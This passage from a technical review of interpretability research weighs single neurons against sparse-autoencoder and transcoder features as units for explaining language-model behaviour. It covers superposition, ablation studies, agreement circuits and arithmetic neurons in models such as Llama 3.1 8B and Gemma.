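Li and Subramani suggest dividing the sets for two tasks into the units they share and the units that belong to only one, then removing each part separately. They did this for whole heads and MLPs that appeared in every example of a task. Removing the shared units did the most damage on every task except addition. For most tasks, removing the exclusive units harmed other tasks at least as much as the task they belonged to. Addition was the exception, since removing its exclusive units reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks.

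They could not repeat this test on neurons, because almost none appeared in every example. The pooled rankings that Han and colleagues used would allow a similar test. One could remove the roughly 6% of top neurons shared by two tasks from different domains, then remove an equal number of the other top neurons. If the shared neurons caused most of the cross-domain damage, excluding them would leave a more task-specific set.

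The choice of comparison tasks matters too. Under RelP, the heads and MLPs for the colour questions overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86 with those for the science questions. The two tasks require different knowledge, but both ask the model to choose a lettered option, so many of the shared units may deal with that format. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks that Han and colleagues used also share a template with two worked examples. To separate a skill from its format, researchers should compare tasks that test different skills in the same format, and tasks that test the same skill in different formats.

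Measuring more than accuracy also helps. If removing a set of neurons greatly raises perplexity on ordinary text, the neurons are probably general. If perplexity stays low but the model stops giving valid answers, the neurons may control the answer format. The best evidence that neurons are task-specific is that, after their removal, the model still writes normally and answers in the right format but gives wrong answers on that task.

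However, excluding general neurons can leave out the ones a task depends on most. Suppose removing one neuron lowers the score on every task by 30 points, while removing another lowers the score on addition by 10 points and doesn't affect other tasks. The specificity gap is 0 for the first neuron and 10 for the second, although addition depends more on the first. A set of only specific neurons can show what distinguishes addition from other tasks, but the model probably could not add with those neurons alone.

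## Whether the single neuron is the right unit

Every method so far scores individual neurons. This makes sense only if neurons are the units a network uses to make decisions, which many researchers doubt. The usual alternative is a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons.

### The argument from superposition

The case against neurons runs in four steps:

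1. A network represents each concept as a direction in activation space.
2. A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons.
3. Some neurons must then help to represent several unrelated concepts, and some concepts must be spread over several neurons.
4. A ranking of neurons can therefore cut across the concepts that caused the decision.

The second step is called superposition. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. If few concepts are present at once, the small overlaps between their directions do little harm.

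Suppose two ReLU neurons represent three concepts:

| Concept present | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Snow | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A later neuron can detect snow by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2 - 0.8)$, which gives 0.2 for snow and 0 for a cat or a car. The cat and car detectors, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 0.8)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.8)$, also respond only to their own concepts. But when a cat and a car appear together, both activations are 1, and the snow detector outputs 0.6 although there is no snow. This kind of error is called interference.

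On a photograph of snow, removing either $h_1$ or $h_2$ stops the snow detector from firing, so both neurons look essential. But detecting cats also requires $h_1$ and detecting cars also requires $h_2$, so removing neurons cannot delete snow alone. Subtracting the pattern (0.6, 0.8) whenever snow is present would delete only snow.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features, some more important than others, into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

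The evidence from real networks is less direct. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) puts the number of features in large models at hundreds of millions or more, compared with the few million MLP neurons in the models Han and colleagues studied. Such counts are unreliable, though, because researchers tend to find more features when they set their extraction methods to allow for more.

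Neurons that respond to unrelated things, called polysemantic neurons, are easier to observe. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) cite a neuron in a ResNet-50 that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. But a response to two concepts does not show that the network uses the neuron for both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects behaviour related to each concept.

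The fourth step is too strong if it means that neuron rankings are wrong. On the photograph of snow, $h_1$ is necessary, whatever else it does. But superposition undermines the label "snow neuron" and any expectation that removing $h_1$ will affect only snow.

### Why the neuron axes are special

Defenders of neurons reply that neurons are not arbitrary directions. In a layer without a nonlinearity, one could rotate all the activations and let the next layer's weights undo the rotation, so no set of axes would be special. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, it turns the weighted sums (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the original sums by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

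Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Training has an incentive to align concepts with them, but may not do so.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether individual neurons are more meaningful than most other directions in a layer's activation space. They took the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and counted how many different visual concepts matched at least one filter. They then applied a random rotation to the layer's activations and counted again. The count fell by 80%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if most directions were as meaningful as the neurons. Partial rotations reduced it by less.

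The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer can reverse it. In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the later layers from scratch on the rotated activations. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% on the original activations. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of matched concepts dropped in both.

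The test shows that neurons match concepts better than random directions do, but other directions could match them better still. In the two-neuron example, the axes match cats and cars, and a random direction would probably match nothing, but snow would have a direction that neither neuron matches. The count also measures only how well filters match labelled concepts, not how the network uses them.

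### Features from sparse autoencoders

To look for directions like the one for snow, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites a layer's activation vector $h$ as a short list of features, then tries to rebuild the vector from the list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$. The list $z$ has many more entries than $h$ (32 times as many in Solinsky and Pakhomov's SAEs), but typically only a few dozen are nonzero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. In the two-neuron example, a perfect SAE would learn the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph of snow would activate only the third.

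Solinsky and Pakhomov used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They found features for plural nouns, plural subjects and upcoming plural verbs. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones. Features for the singular had less influence, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Larger models gave similar results. In Pythia-70M, only some of the features that marked plural nouns affected the verb, so features need causal tests just as neurons do.

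SAEs have drawbacks that neurons do not. An SAE never rebuilds the activation vector exactly, and whatever it misses may still affect the decision. Training the largest SAEs takes billions of tokens. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that the results are unstable across training runs.

The training objective can also distort the features. A larger SAE may split one concept into several narrower features (feature splitting), or a specific feature may take over part of a general one (absorption). Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, traces both to the objective and proves that no optimal feature is active only when another feature is. Suppose an SAE has a feature for dogs and one for poodles, and every poodle activates both. Fewer features would be active if the poodle feature included the dog direction, so the objective favors a solution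 in which the dog feature stays off for poodles. Removing the dog feature would then leave the network's information about poodles intact, so a ranking of features can also fail to match the real causes.

Dorrell found that real sparse autoencoders satisfy such conditions on their training data, but violate them more as the data becomes less similar to it. The features a sparse autoencoder finds can therefore depend on the texts it was trained on.

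### Subject–verb agreement with neurons alone

Arora and colleagues tested whether these costs buy a smaller explanation. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four agreement tasks, with 300 pairs of sentences per task for scoring neurons and 40 others for evaluation:

| Task | Start of sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subject | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
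| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

As in the agreement pairs described earlier, the quantity of interest $m$ is the difference between the two verbs' logits. A circuit $C$ is a set of components that supposedly does the task. Let $m(C)$ be the value of $m$ when every component outside the circuit is fixed at its mean, $m(\bar C)$ the value when the circuit itself is fixed instead, $m(\varnothing)$ the value when everything is fixed, and $m(M)$ the value for the intact model. Then

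$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{circuit completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0, so despite the name, lower completeness is better. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of attribution scores, which concerns their sum.) The table applies both measures to the four-neuron network, with zeros in place of means:

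| Circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit completeness |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 1 | 0 |

Because $h_1$ is sufficient but not necessary, only the second measure reveals that the first circuit is missing a redundant neuron.

Arora and colleagues first ranked components with integrated gradients. Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP outputs, which are taken after the projection. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs as "neurons", which made SAE features look much better. With activations, most of the gap between neurons and SAE features disappeared, although SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits.

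Switching to RelP closed the rest of the gap between neurons and SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The roughly 200 neurons mentioned earlier scored nearly perfectly on both measures, though the model has 458,752 MLP neurons at every token. The SAE circuits could also include the reconstruction error as a component, which improves their scores without explaining anything.

Neurons also remained competitive in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in Llama when Arora and colleagues scored components without the partner sentence. They suggest that newer architectures, such as gated MLPs, may favour sparse use of neurons.

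Even in a small circuit, a neuron can have more than one meaning. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the neuron with the highest score at the subject has negative activations on plural English subjects and positive ones on Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "can". Another important neuron is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. These examples show why a label based on one set of examples can mislead. Treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units would resolve part of this problem.

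### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tested whether neurons can reveal the intermediate steps of a decision. They gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this question, the model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high RelP scores. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", mostly as the labels would predict. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

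A single "say a capital" neuron had a surprisingly large effect. Setting its activation to between zero and twice its normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. The model then answered, for example, "Texas" instead of "Austin", as if it had stopped after the first step.

These are good demonstrations that neurons can meaningfully control a decision. They are weaker evidence that the 23 neurons make up the whole mechanism, because the researchers selected them by hand, left out more than 90% of the high-scoring neurons, and excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset. Multiplying an activation by −4 can also push it far outside its normal range, so large multipliers give better evidence of what a group of neurons can do than of what it usually does.

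The agreement results are limited in a different way, because all the sentences, including the held-out pairs, follow the same few templates. The held-out pairs therefore test new words but not new constructions. More importantly, narrow data can hide superposition. If we tested the two-neuron network only on cats and cars, each neuron would seem to have one function, because the data would not include snow.

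As the previous section described, few neurons recurred across examples on a wider range of tasks. Superposition is one possible reason. But Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that circuits of learned features do not solve the problems of consistency and specificity either.

### Groups of neurons

Arithmetic is one case where the relevant neurons are few but work in groups. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer, that help add numbers. The model reuses them for questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February.

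The neurons fall into separate clusters, each of which computes the sum in a different repeating pattern. A pattern with period $T$ has two coordinates:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}, \qquad \sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}$$

With $T = 10$, the sums 14 and 24 have the same coordinates, so this pattern tracks the last digit. With $T = 2$, it tracks whether the sum is odd or even. Several neurons together represent one quantity, so the natural unit here is a cluster. A ranking of single neurons could find all 28 neurons, but it would not show which ones are in the same cluster.

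### Are learned features neurons in disguise?

The most direct comparison of the two units is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 public transcoders for features whose incoming and outgoing weights both closely matched those of a single neuron.

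Such features were common in later layers. In the smallest Gemma 3 model studied, with 1 billion parameters, they made up 5.9% of the transcoder's features but 57.9% of its feature activations. In the largest, with 27 billion, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. These features were much rarer in early layers.

The transcoder features that matched single neurons were also the most reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, about 9,800 of 32,000 features appeared in both, and about 7,600 of those matched single neurons. With a million features per transcoder, the number shared rose only to about 22,000. Most of the additional features therefore depended on the random start, which makes it doubtful that the model itself uses them.

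Neurons also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. The researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction to their combined output. Transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately, so some of what they capture seems to have little effect on the predictions. The neurons did badly without the correction, so they still needed some extra training.

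*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about how easy neurons are to interpret. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, this holds mainly for a neuron's strongest activations. Over its full range, a neuron responds to a wider mixture of things than a transcoder feature does. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) likewise predicted neurons' activations better by dividing each neuron's responses into several concepts than by giving it a single description.

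Neurons did worst on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and, for each one, found the feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for the neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that also responded to other things, and none specific to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did isolate the colour.

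In the two-neuron example, snow has no neuron of its own. This may be less common in mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons and use only some of them for each token. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, one such model, the best neuron's top example contained the phrase 20.1% of the time.
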